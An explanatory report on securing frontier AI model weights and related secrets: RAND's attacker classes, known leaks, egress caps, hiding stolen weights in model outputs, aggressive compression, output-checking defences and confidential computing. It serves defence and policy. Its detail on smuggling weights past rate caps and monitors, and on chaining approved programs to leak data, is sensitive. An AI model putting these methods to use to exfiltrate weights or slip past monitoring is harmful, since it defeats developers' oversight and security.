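# Protecting frontier AI model weights and release plans from competitors and states

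## What is kept secret, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. They keep secret the weights of their models (the numbers a model learns in training), the research methods and plans behind the next model, the dates and terms of coming releases, and some details of their own safety rules. Rival companies want these secrets to save money and win customers. Governments also want some of them, mostly for other reasons, and a government can assign a thousand people to obtaining them.

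### From training run to user

A language model is a long chain of multiplications and additions with a fixed layout, called the architecture, and billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called the weights. Training sets the weights. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for each possible next word, and the software shifts every weight slightly to make the true next word more probable. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this step for weeks or months. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND that much later work on this subject builds on, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now old models.

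During a training run, the developer periodically saves the current weights to disk so that a hardware fault does not destroy a month of work. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model, though perhaps a half-trained one, and anyone who copies it has the model as it stood at that moment. Researchers later take copies to refine and test, and the finished copy goes to the machines that answer customers, so the weights rarely sit in one place. RAND considered five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations that a separate organisation runs on its own premises.

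Serving a model means loading a copy of its weights into the memory of chips in a data centre and running users' requests through it. Users receive the replies, but the weights stay in the data centre. Producing the weights costs a fortune, while each request costs very little. RAND estimated in 2024 that the cost was under half a cent for about 750 words. This difference makes the weights attractive to thieves, who would need only enough chips to run the model and a knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks a thief might work out from the structure of the weights.

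### The four assets

Model weights are the easiest of the four to picture because they are a file. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights the company published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights take up 5.6 terabytes. That is too much for a person to memorise, and moving it out of a building takes time. An egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave a protected system, relies on that delay.

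An algorithmic insight is a technique or piece of design knowledge that improves AI systems or makes them cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the weights study, includes methods for the main training run, methods for improving a model afterwards, and tricks for running it faster or getting better answers out of it. These insights range from ideas that take a few sentences to explain to whole training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. Training plans belong in the same category, since they describe how large the next run will be and which data and methods it will use. A rival who reads such a plan learns which ideas the developer trusts enough to commit its chips to.

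A release plan is what a developer intends to launch, when, to whom and with which limits. It fits in a text message.

A safety threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards, restrict a model or stop. Developers usually make these commitments public in safety frameworks. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, counts 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. A developer may still keep secret the test questions, how close its current model came to the threshold, and exactly what triggers a filter.

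The table compares the four. The first two rows draw on RAND's two studies, and the last two are judgements based on how companies launch products and publish frameworks.

| Asset | Size | Who has it | How long it stays valuable | Can the developer undo a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Terabytes | Staff and systems with access; experts dispute whether this should be a few dozen people or many more | Commercially, until cheaper or newer models match it | No. Nobody can recall the copies |
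| Algorithmic insights and training plans | From one sentence to a large codebase | Research teams, and often the engineers who apply the methods | Weeks to years, depending on how soon others find the same thing | No. The developer can only move on to the next method, or change the plan |
| Release plans | A date and a few lines | Executives, product and sales staff, launch partners, outside testers | Until the announcement | Partly. The developer can change the date or the terms, at a cost |
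| Safety thresholds (unpublished detail) | A few pages, plus test sets | Safety and security staff, outside evaluators | Until the next revision of the tests | Partly. The developer can write new tests |

Stolen weights lose commercial value as training becomes more efficient. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates that from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace holds, a rival can match today's model with half the computing power in eight months and an eighth of it in two years, so stealing the weights would save it less. The risk of misuse lasts longer. A model that can help someone break into a power company still has that ability after the market has moved on, so a developer worried about misuse has to guard old weights for longer than one worried about sales.

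Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a stolen insight gives an advantage that carries over from one generation of models to the next, but only to someone who already has the computing power, data and engineers to train with it. They also found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. For example, the attention mechanism behind nearly all current language models is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

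### Theft and the things people confuse with it

In security, exfiltration means moving data out of a protected system without permission. Someone who exfiltrates a model's weights has the model itself, can remove its safeguards by further training, and can run it where the developer can't monitor it or shut it down.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes open-weight models as ones whose weights anyone may download. RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model is pointless once its developer has published it. A leak and an open release therefore have much the same effect, but they differ in whether the developer consented and whether anyone checked beforehand that the model was safe to release.

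Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. The original model's weights never leave the data centre, and the copier gets only an approximation of the model. RAND still listed distillation as an attack because it was studying the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, which is broader than exfiltration.

Account misuse takes even less, because the criminals can use the model only until somebody revokes the credentials. They steal a company's login details and run a model at that company's expense, a practice that Google's security researchers call "LLMjacking". *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports the researchers' finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents and reached a total of $1 million for some victims. Account misuse and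 distillation can overlap, since a distiller needs many answers from a model and may open false accounts to get them. Anthropic's complaint against three Chinese companies in February 2026 involved roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

Politicians and companies often call distillation "model theft", so anyone who takes the phrase literally in the news will think far more weights have been stolen than the evidence supports.

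### What competitors want and what states want

A company that obtains a rival's model weights or methods can skip part of the research spending and charge less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fear that imitations will undercut their prices and draw away their customers, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Buyers' behaviour gives this fear some basis. In a joint report of November 2026 with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that cost, the freedom to customise and near-frontier performance were driving American firms to Chinese open-weight models. The two committees were arguing for countermeasures, so their account of how far Chinese progress depends on American models deserves more caution than their account of why firms buy. Release plans are also useful to competitors, because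 a company that knows a rival's launch date can bring its own forward or cut prices the week before.

A state may want a model's weights so that it can use the model's capabilities. Representative Bill Huizenga, arguing for sanctions on Chinese copying, pointed to the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. A state can use such a model inside its own agencies without selling anything. It may also want intelligence on what the other side's systems can do, how soon the next one will arrive, and where their safeguards fail. A release plan or a table of unpublished test results could be useful for this even without the model.

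An intruder who can read weights or training data may also be able to sabotage a model by altering them, either to degrade it or to plant a hidden behaviour in it. RAND's weights study dealt only with confidentiality, so a developer that meets one of its security levels has shown some protection against theft but rather little against tampering.

In practice, competitors and states are not always separate adversaries. Nextgov notes that American policy analysts often cite a 2017 Chinese law that obliges companies to assist state intelligence work. A Chinese competitor might pass what it learns to the state, or get help from state hackers in obtaining information. A developer that bases its defences on a rival's own budget could therefore badly underestimate its attackers.

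### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND's scale of operational capacity lets security teams specify how strong an attacker they are preparing for. It rates a single operation from OC1 to OC5 by its people, time and money. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5, that would likely stop an operation of that class.

| Class | Staff | Time | Budget | Typical actors | Level that answers it |
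|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual hackers; strong groups making a low-priority attempt | SL2: likely stops most such attempts |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
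| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4: likely stops most standard operations |
| OC5 | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most |

The gap in capability between OC3 and OC4 is larger than the difference in budgets suggests. State operations have advantages that no criminal group can buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications infrastructure, and the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC3 includes both a ten-person hacking crew and a single senior researcher who has very little money but no need to break in. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a comparable investment,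 even though the measures only partly overlap.

The top level, SL5, is deliberately worded more weakly. RAND held in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve it, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. There are matching levels for algorithmic insights, and an organisation may reasonably choose a different level for each asset.

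RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. The 32 were 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), six national security officials, six figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The team used the interviews and the literature to compile 38 attack vectors, which are distinct techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Many are routine, like tricking an employee out of a password or exploiting software that nobody has updated. Others involve bribery, planted job candidates, tampered equipment from suppliers, or reading a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions. The team included a vector if it found a real case of its use, if several experts vouched for cases that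 are not public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5, against a target with ordinary corporate security. RAND assigned the countermeasure for each vector to the security level meant to stop the weakest class that scored above 1. The experts rated eight vectors as likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals would have no reason to defend against them.

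RAND acknowledges that the scores are rounded impressions of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but less on the higher levels, where some held that SL3 measures would stop every attacker and others that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, with some insisting on the low tens and others calling such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The scale is therefore a fairly dependable guide to practice at its lower levels, while its upper levels provide shared terms for discussing a question the experts had not settled.

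### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with RAND's 2024 claim that a leading model had already leaked irretrievably at least once, and arguably twice. RAND cites press reports on Meta's LLaMA in March 2023 and on a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

The LLaMA and Mistral leaks both seem to have come through people whom the developer had allowed to have the weights, rather than through a break-in. Meta had been giving LLaMA to approved researchers when somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Mistral's chief executive attributed the other leak to an employee of a customer with early access. The 2025 finding of no confirmed theft stands if theft means covertly taking weights from the developer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, however, count it as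 unauthorised transfer when an insider passes on an insight. If theft likewise includes a trusted recipient passing on weights, the public record holds two cases. "No confirmed theft" is therefore a fair summary only if it also mentions the two leaks.

In April 2026 a group of senators wrote to the heads of nine companies. They asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access and how many Chinese nationals with access to weights it employs, and set a deadline of 20 May, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). They also asked whether each company could prevent Chinese actors from stealing its models and whether it had a policy of telling the government about threats it detects (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

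On 30 September Representative Ro Khanna of Silicon Valley, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illicit access to their weights. He also asked them to describe their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters dispatch by Alper, reported that few cases of stolen weights had come to light, and named none. The companies did not immediately reply to Reuters, and none appears to have published an answer to Khanna or to the senators since.

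The closest thing to a newer case is a pair of breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks, a California company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig reports that a financially motivated criminal group took billing records and credentials in the first. In the second, attackers entered through an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and took datasets and what the report calls "other AI-related data". Fireworks did not say that this included weights. RAND had listed this route, a supplier with access, and the attackers reached development machines without needing the resources of a state.

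How much an absence of public cases reveals depends on how often a theft would become public. If each theft independently has a chance *d* of coming to light within the period, *N* thefts all stay hidden with probability (1 − *d*)^*N*. When *d* is 90 per cent, even one theft would stay hidden only 10 per cent of the time, so an absence of public cases is good evidence that no theft happened. When *d* is 10 per cent, five thefts would all stay hidden 59 per cent of the time, so the same absence is very weak evidence.

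The value of *d* surely differs by thief. When somebody posts stolen weights on the internet, as happened with LLaMA, the theft is discovered the same day. A company that sold a stolen model would run a real risk of being exposed by researchers or former employees. A state can run a stolen copy inside its own agencies without revealing it to outsiders, and the developer may not notice the theft because copying leaves the original in place. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a breach. The record is therefore decent evidence against public dumping and open commercial use, but weak evidence about espionage.

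A clean record does not prove that a company's defences are good. Google and Microsoft, which both now hold frontier weights, have each lost other valuable secrets to intruders. Rivals have also had cheaper ways to catch up, through distillation and models that other companies gave away, so they may not have needed to try to steal weights.

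## Limiting how fast weights can leave a data centre

Frontier weights run to terabytes, far more than most of what hackers steal, so a thief who has broken in and found them still has to move a very large file through the owner's network. An egress limit slows that transfer by capping the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte takes 80 seconds over a 100-gigabit-per-second link, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, but more than nine days at a limit of 10 megabits per second.

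### The parts of an egress limit

The developer first draws a single boundary around every machine that can read the weights and routes all outgoing traffic through it. This is hard because researchers copy checkpoints, engineers download logs and backup systems duplicate disks. If even one connection bypasses the boundary, an attacker can use it to send the weights out and avoid the cap on outgoing traffic.

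A device at the data centre's boundary caps outgoing data at a fixed rate. Software on the servers could also enforce the cap, but an intruder who took over the servers could change the setting. A separate device keeps enforcing it even if the servers are compromised. The cap applies only to outgoing data, so users can still send in long documents and engineers can still load new training data.

A speed cap alone does not stop someone from stealing weights slowly. At 10 megabits per second, 3.2 terabytes can leave in thirty days, enough for three copies of a one-terabyte model. The developer therefore also records how much data has left, where it went and which job it belonged to. Alarms flag unusual peaks and mismatches, such as a server that has answered a thousand questions but sent out enough data for ten thousand. The security system can then block the suspicious traffic while staff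 investigate.

The cap gives those staff time to respond. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) sort leaks by speed in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. Some leaks finish before anyone can react. Others last days or weeks, so a response team has a chance to interrupt them. If a leak takes months or years, the model may have no commercial value by the time it is fully copied, though it may still be dangerous.

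### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs is

t = S / (c × r)

where S is the size of the weights in bits, r is the rate in bits per second at which the thief can get data out, and c is the compression factor, meaning how many times smaller the thief can make the file before sending it. The table applies this to an imaginary model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each, so S is 8 × 10^12 bits. The model, the rates and the compression factors are all illustrative.

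| Rate available to the thief | No compression | 7-fold compression | 16-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s (no cap) | 80 seconds | 11 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 32 hours | 14 hours |
| 0.1 Mbit/s | 926 days | 132 days | 58 days |

The formula can also be used to find the rate limit for a given theft time. A developer that wants a theft to take at least a year, and fears the thief could compress the weights 16-fold, has to limit the thief to about 16,000 bits per second, about a third of the speed of a late-1990s dial-up modem.

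The required t depends on how long an intruder can go unnoticed, which may be weeks. In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic that contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a key to models they were not supposed to use, including Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access path had stayed open for several weeks, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it. Nobody took any weights, and an egress limit would not have prevented this kind of misuse. But finding the problem took much longer than containing it, and a thief who stayed hidden that long behind a 10-megabit cap could have taken the whole imaginary model, even without compressing it.

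### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic announced its egress controls in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4. They belong to AI Safety Level 3, a tier of its safety framework designed to stop criminals, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not a state operation aimed specifically at the company. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) described the controls as preliminary and, unlike most of the other measures it lists, experimental. The company had adopted more than 100 security controls, many of them established practice elsewhere.

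Before they could set a limit, Anthropic's staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems. Anthropic reported that this work had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, even though the limits were not yet tight enough to stop anyone. It expected to lower the limits over time until removing the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for an intruder who had compromised much of the rest of its network. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and it regarded the egress controls as preparation for that.

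In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic listed egress controls first among ten notable measures and no longer called them preliminary. It claimed only that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The programme was still not meant to stop state attackers with new hacking techniques, or insiders who could get access to systems that process the weights. Defending against them, the company wrote, "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

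Neither document gives the cap. Anthropic has good reason to withhold it, because a thief who knew the alarm threshold could stay below it. But without the cap, outsiders cannot put Anthropic's r into the formula or tell whether the limits have tightened since 2025.

### Serving the public widens the channel

A developer that sells access to a model has to send answers to its customers, so it can't set the cap below what they need. Suppose a service produces one million tokens a second, a token being a word or a piece of a word. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, identifying each one takes 17 bits, so the answers amount to 17 megabits per second, or 184 gigabytes a day. Every 5.4 days, they add up to as much data as the imaginary model's weights. This volume is realistic, since Rinberg and colleagues, citing RAND, report that such services often have hundreds of gigabytes of traffic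 a day.

A thief could not use all of the permitted traffic for stolen data, because every customer would then receive nonsense. But an intruder who controls the servers could hide a little data inside normal-looking answers, a practice called steganography, and an accomplice could collect it as an ordinary user. The traffic would stay under the cap and go only to permitted destinations.

A model that only the developer's own staff use is much easier to contain. If researchers need 1,000 tokens a second to cross the boundary, the cap can be 17,000 bits per second, and the uncompressed weights would take about 15 years to leave. Automated research systems may generate far more text, but most of it can stay inside, and only the results need to leave. Deciding to release a model therefore affects its security, since in this example release raises the cap a thousandfold.

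*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models the theft of weights through a public service. It assumes an intruder who already controls the server and can read the weights on it, but who cannot physically remove a disk and must hide all the stolen data in legitimate-looking output. In its version of the formula, r is the product of the amount of data each user receives per day, the number of accounts the thief controls, and the share of the output that can carry hidden data. The paper also assumes that the defender has a fixed chance p of discovering the theft each day, so a theft lasting t days succeeds with probability (1 − p)^t.

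The paper's example assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, and a thief who controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data they receive to carry the weights. At these upper limits, if each user receives ten pages of text a day, the formula gives 6,000 days to take out the full weights, or 188 days if they are compressed 32-fold. If each user also receives one image a day, the full weights take 118 days and the compressed weights 3.7 days. With half an hour each of audio and video, even the uncompressed weights could be taken out in under four hours.

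The times depend heavily on the kind of media, so Brown and colleagues propose separating the machines that hold the language model from those that turn its output into images or speech. Only text then has to cross the boundary around the weights. This works only if a separate program, rather than the language model itself, generates the images or speech. Brown and colleagues also recommend Greenblatt's 2024 proposal to compress answers before sending them, which lets the developer set a lower cap without turning customers away.

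Detection matters at least as much. Brown and colleagues set p, the daily chance of detection, at 0.1 per cent, a value they call highly situational. At that rate, the text-only theft has about a 0.25 per cent chance of success without compression and 83 per cent with it. The compressed theft succeeds only 15 per cent of the time if p is 1 per cent, and almost never if p is 5 per cent. The model also keeps p the same however fast the thief works. In practice, a thief who takes more data each day should be easier to spot, so the very short theft times for video probably overstate the thief's chances.

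### How far the weights can shrink

Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, and can usually get to about a quarter of the original size before quality suffers. Their compressed models have to run quickly, but a thief's copy doesn't. A thief can also accept a damaged copy and repair it with some further training after the theft. Brown and colleagues tested how much smaller this could make the file, using two small open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They measured the repaired copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where random guessing scores about 25%.

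| Model | Bits per parameter | Reduction from 16 bits | Reduction from 8 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | | | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, compressed | 2.03 | 8-fold | 4-fold | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 7-fold | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 14-fold | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | | | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, compressed | 3.01 | 5-fold | 3-fold | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 4-fold | 61.2 |
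| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 5-fold | 48.5 |

The paper's headline result is 16-fold to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 16-fold figure comes from the smaller model, which lost 1.6 points on the exam when compressed to 1.15 bits. When predicting ordinary web text, however, the same compressed copy gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average than the original did. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but it got only a twentieth as much repair training, so the results don't show whether larger models are harder to compress.

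Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model might be compressed 160-fold. They based this on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test whether the model still worked. The match improved as models grew, which is a worrying sign, but it does not measure how much ability a model loses when compressed.

The compression factor also depends on the precision of the original weights. Brown and colleagues count from 16-bit weights. If the developer already stores its model at 8 bits, a copy at 1.15 bits is only about seven times smaller. Compressing that model 16-fold, as in the last column of the table of theft times, would require half a bit per parameter, which is below the lowest level at which they gave a model the exam. They went lower with Pythia, a family of small research models, but measured only how well those predicted text.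 Seven-fold is therefore better supported for an 8-bit model, but a developer choosing a cap should still plan for 16-fold, because frontier models are far larger than the models tested and an egress limit based on too low a compression factor would fail without anyone noticing.

Brown and colleagues also tried changing the weights to counter theft. Retraining a model so that it compresses badly raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 per cent. They also tried changing the weights at intervals so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together, but a capable attacker could undo this. The most promising measure was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and it survived further training, though the team did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark doesn't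 slow a theft, but if a stolen copy surfaced, the developer could use it to identify which data centre to investigate.

### Checking the answers for hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, address hidden data more directly. Their method relies on how software picks each token from a language model's list of probabilities, using random numbers derived from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the same model, prompt and seed should therefore get exactly the same answer. To hide data in an answer, an intruder has to choose some tokens that the model would not have produced from that seed.

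In this design, the server that handles customers' requests logs every prompt, answer and seed. A second, isolated server takes a random sample of the logs and checks them against a trusted copy of the model. It reads each finished answer in a single pass and works out what the model should have produced at each position, which is several times faster than generating the answer again. Security staff investigate any significant differences.

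Even answers that haven't been tampered with don't always match the checking server's exactly, because computers round numbers and chips may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. This occasionally changes which of two close candidate tokens is chosen, as happened at about 2 per cent of tokens in the team's experiments. The checking server therefore scores each token by how likely it is that rounding alone would have produced it, and flags the unlikely ones.

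A careful thief could still hide data in choices that the checker would accept. Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most data such a thief could send. If the checker would accept k tokens at some position, the choice between them can carry at most log₂ k bits, so a choice between two tokens can carry one bit and a single acceptable token carries nothing. Adding up these limits across an answer gives a ceiling that holds for any hiding technique, as long as the checker correctly identifies which tokens are acceptable.

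They tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ceiling was below 0.5 per cent of the information in the output, and they conclude that a thief would need more than 200 times as long. If the same figure held for the imaginary trillion-parameter model, a thief could use only 0.085 of the 17 megabits per second of public answers. Stealing the weights would then take about three years instead of 5.4 days, or 68 days with 16-fold compression. Checking could therefore make a busy public service about as hard to steal from as one capped at 0.1 megabits per second.

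It is too early to count on that. The paper gives two different rates of false alarms, under 1 per cent in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. If a developer checked all one million tokens a second, a rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 false alarms every second, and 0.01 per cent would mean 100. The authors tested ordinary conversations and leave open how much more an attacker could send with prompts chosen for the purpose. They also left out a common technique for speeding up models, in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to approve.

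The guarantee holds only if the intruder can't reach the logs or the checking server, and if the weights have no other way out of the data centre. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server almost entirely disconnected, which is practical because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. Their scheme detects hidden data but doesn't by itself stop it from leaving. A developer could hold each answer until it had passed the check, but customers would then have to wait.

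### The cap in the SL5 draft

The most demanding design for an egress limit comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group set up in March 2025 that works with security staff from the frontier developers. It aims to make RAND's top security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, puts every machine that can read the weights into a "weight enclave" inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how much data can leave. The design also includes monitoring and alarms, but the cap is meant to hold even if all of them fail.

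The draft does not set a specific limit, because it depends on the size of the model and the attackers the developer is planning for. It suggests several ways to work within a low limit. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can run inside the enclave. The developer can also remove the model's working notes before an answer leaves, or send out a summary of many results instead of the results themselves.

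Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to doing AI research by themselves. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The design suits that case, but it doesn't allow public access to the same model, because customers can't reach a network without outside connections. To sell access, the company would have to run a separate copy under weaker protection, and a thief would target that copy.

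The cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and where they aren't, the developer needs other controls. This assumption holds for a trillion-parameter model used by a research team, but much less well for a small model. At 8 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters would pass through a cap of 0.1 megabits per second in about a week, even without compression. The cap does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because a megabyte of training code would get through in 80 seconds.

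The cap is most disruptive for developers that train one model across several data centres. After each training step, the sites have to combine their corrections to the weights. There is one correction for every weight, so an uncompressed exchange is about as large as the model. At 10 megabits per second, a single exchange for the hypothetical model would take more than nine days, and a training run needs many thousands of them. If the network equipment let this traffic through quickly, it would also let through a stolen file of the same size.

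In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, each enclave stays within one facility, no network connects it directly to another enclave, and anything too large for the cap travels on encrypted disks. They concede that this rule may make training across sites infeasible. Their one alternative, which they call speculative, is to let each site train separately by trial and error and to carry the corrections between sites once a day. They list as an open question whether encryption could make long-distance lines safe enough against a state, and ask for other ideas if it can't. Until someone answers that question, a developer following the draft would have to fit its largest training runs into one facility. Copying the finished model to another site would also require a courier, but only one trip per new version.

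## Defending weights against criminals, insiders and states

An egress limit matters only once a thief has reached the weights, whereas most other defences are meant to prevent that access. Which of these a developer needs depends on whether the weights are stored on disk, being updated during a training run, or loaded onto chips to serve customers.

### In storage

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so each extra copy gives the developer another place to defend. Developers were still reducing the number of copies in May 2025. In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that some weights were still on researchers' own machines, including laptops.

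RAND recommends that a developer encrypt the copies of the weights it has to keep and grant access by role, so that engineers can read the weights only if their job requires it. But encryption replaces a very large secret, the weights, with a tiny one, the key. A typical key is 32 bytes long, so no egress limit would stop someone from copying it out. Developers can keep keys in separate hardware that decrypts data on request but never outputs the key.

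A single employee who controls that hardware could still steal everything. Two-person authorisation means that nobody can copy weights, decrypt them or change who has access without a colleague's approval. In a weak version, software checks that two people have approved, so an intruder who controls the software can bypass the check. In a stronger version, each person holds part of a cryptographic secret, and both parts are needed to carry out the action.

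The two-person rule is weaker if people can pick their partners. Suppose 50 people may approve such operations and an intelligence agency has recruited two of them. If the system chooses two approvers at random, the chance that it chooses both recruits is 1 in 1,225. If staff choose for themselves, the recruits will choose each other. American federal guidance suggests rotating the duty for this reason. It also warns that waiting for a second person can be dangerous in an emergency.

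### In training

Weights are somewhat easier to guard during training than in deployment. Jain, Go and Mahajan (*CloakLM*, 2026) point out that weights in training change constantly and stay within a few closely managed clusters. But researchers want to run new code alongside them all day, and any program that can read the weights can also copy them.

A developer can set its machines to run only approved software. Engineers review and test each new program, then sign it with a cryptographic key, and the machines check the signature before running it. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would ban live coding inside the weight enclave, so a researcher who could once have tried a small fix in a minute would have to wait for the review. To keep research moving, the draft would let people and AI systems try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the closed network, in confined environments with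 no direct access to the weights.

Signatures don't fully solve the problem, because an intruder may be able to misuse approved programs by combining them. For example, one approved program might copy numbers between two parts of memory, and another might write a log. An intruder who ran them in the wrong order could write the weights into the log. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The chip's built-in software could allow only an approved sequence of operations, or engineers could fuse many small operations into a few larger ones and check that these cannot leak data, alone or together. They list it as an open question whether either would work for the jobs developers actually run.

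### In service

Once a model is on sale, its weights stay unchanged in the memory of many chips for long periods, often in data centres that belong to another company. Jain and colleagues describe three places from which an attacker could reach them without breaking into the developer's own software: another computer on the same management network, another customer's chip that shares the same high-speed links, and the server itself, if the attacker can open it. In earlier research they cite, a passive listener on the connection between a computer and its AI chip reconstructed a neural network exactly. Standard software makes this easier by storing weights in long, orderly blocks of memory.

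Confidential computing is the main answer to these attacks. In a workshop and survey that Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, organised among security experts, it ranked fourth in importance among all proposed measures. It works in several steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip.
2. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs that record with the key. This signed record is called an attestation.
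3. The developer's system checks the attestation and sends the encrypted weights only if the chip is genuine and runs the expected software.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in a region of memory that the host computer cannot read, even if an intruder has full control of the host.
5. The chip encrypts anything sensitive before it leaves that region.

Current chips store the weights unencrypted in their main memory, even though people often call confidential computing "encryption in use". Jain and colleagues explain that the chips instead control who may read that memory, because decrypting the weights at every read would be far too slow. Someone with the right equipment who opened the server might therefore still recover them. Jain and colleagues estimate that confidential computing makes answers take 10 to 20 per cent longer. They also say that most models run without it, but they were promoting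 a different defence, so that claim deserves some caution.

Their own software scatters and shuffles the weights in memory so that a stolen snapshot is hard to reassemble. They present it as a way to make theft take more effort. It fails against an intruder who has taken over the server's operating system and can look up where each piece went.

Today's chips also fall short of what Thiergart and colleagues want. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation relies on a protected area in the host computer's CPU rather than on the AI chip alone, and chip makers do not promise protection against physical attack. Software updates can't fix this, so a developer has to persuade a chip maker to change the design years before the chips go on sale.

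### RAND's controls for stopping criminals

Until 2026, developers aiming for RAND's third security level had a description of the goal but no full list of steps for reaching it. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, proposes 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that are highly feasible for organised criminals or insiders. The 2024 study had listed 38 vectors and found eight infeasible for anyone weaker than a state, so the 31 vectors roughly match the earlier list without those eight.

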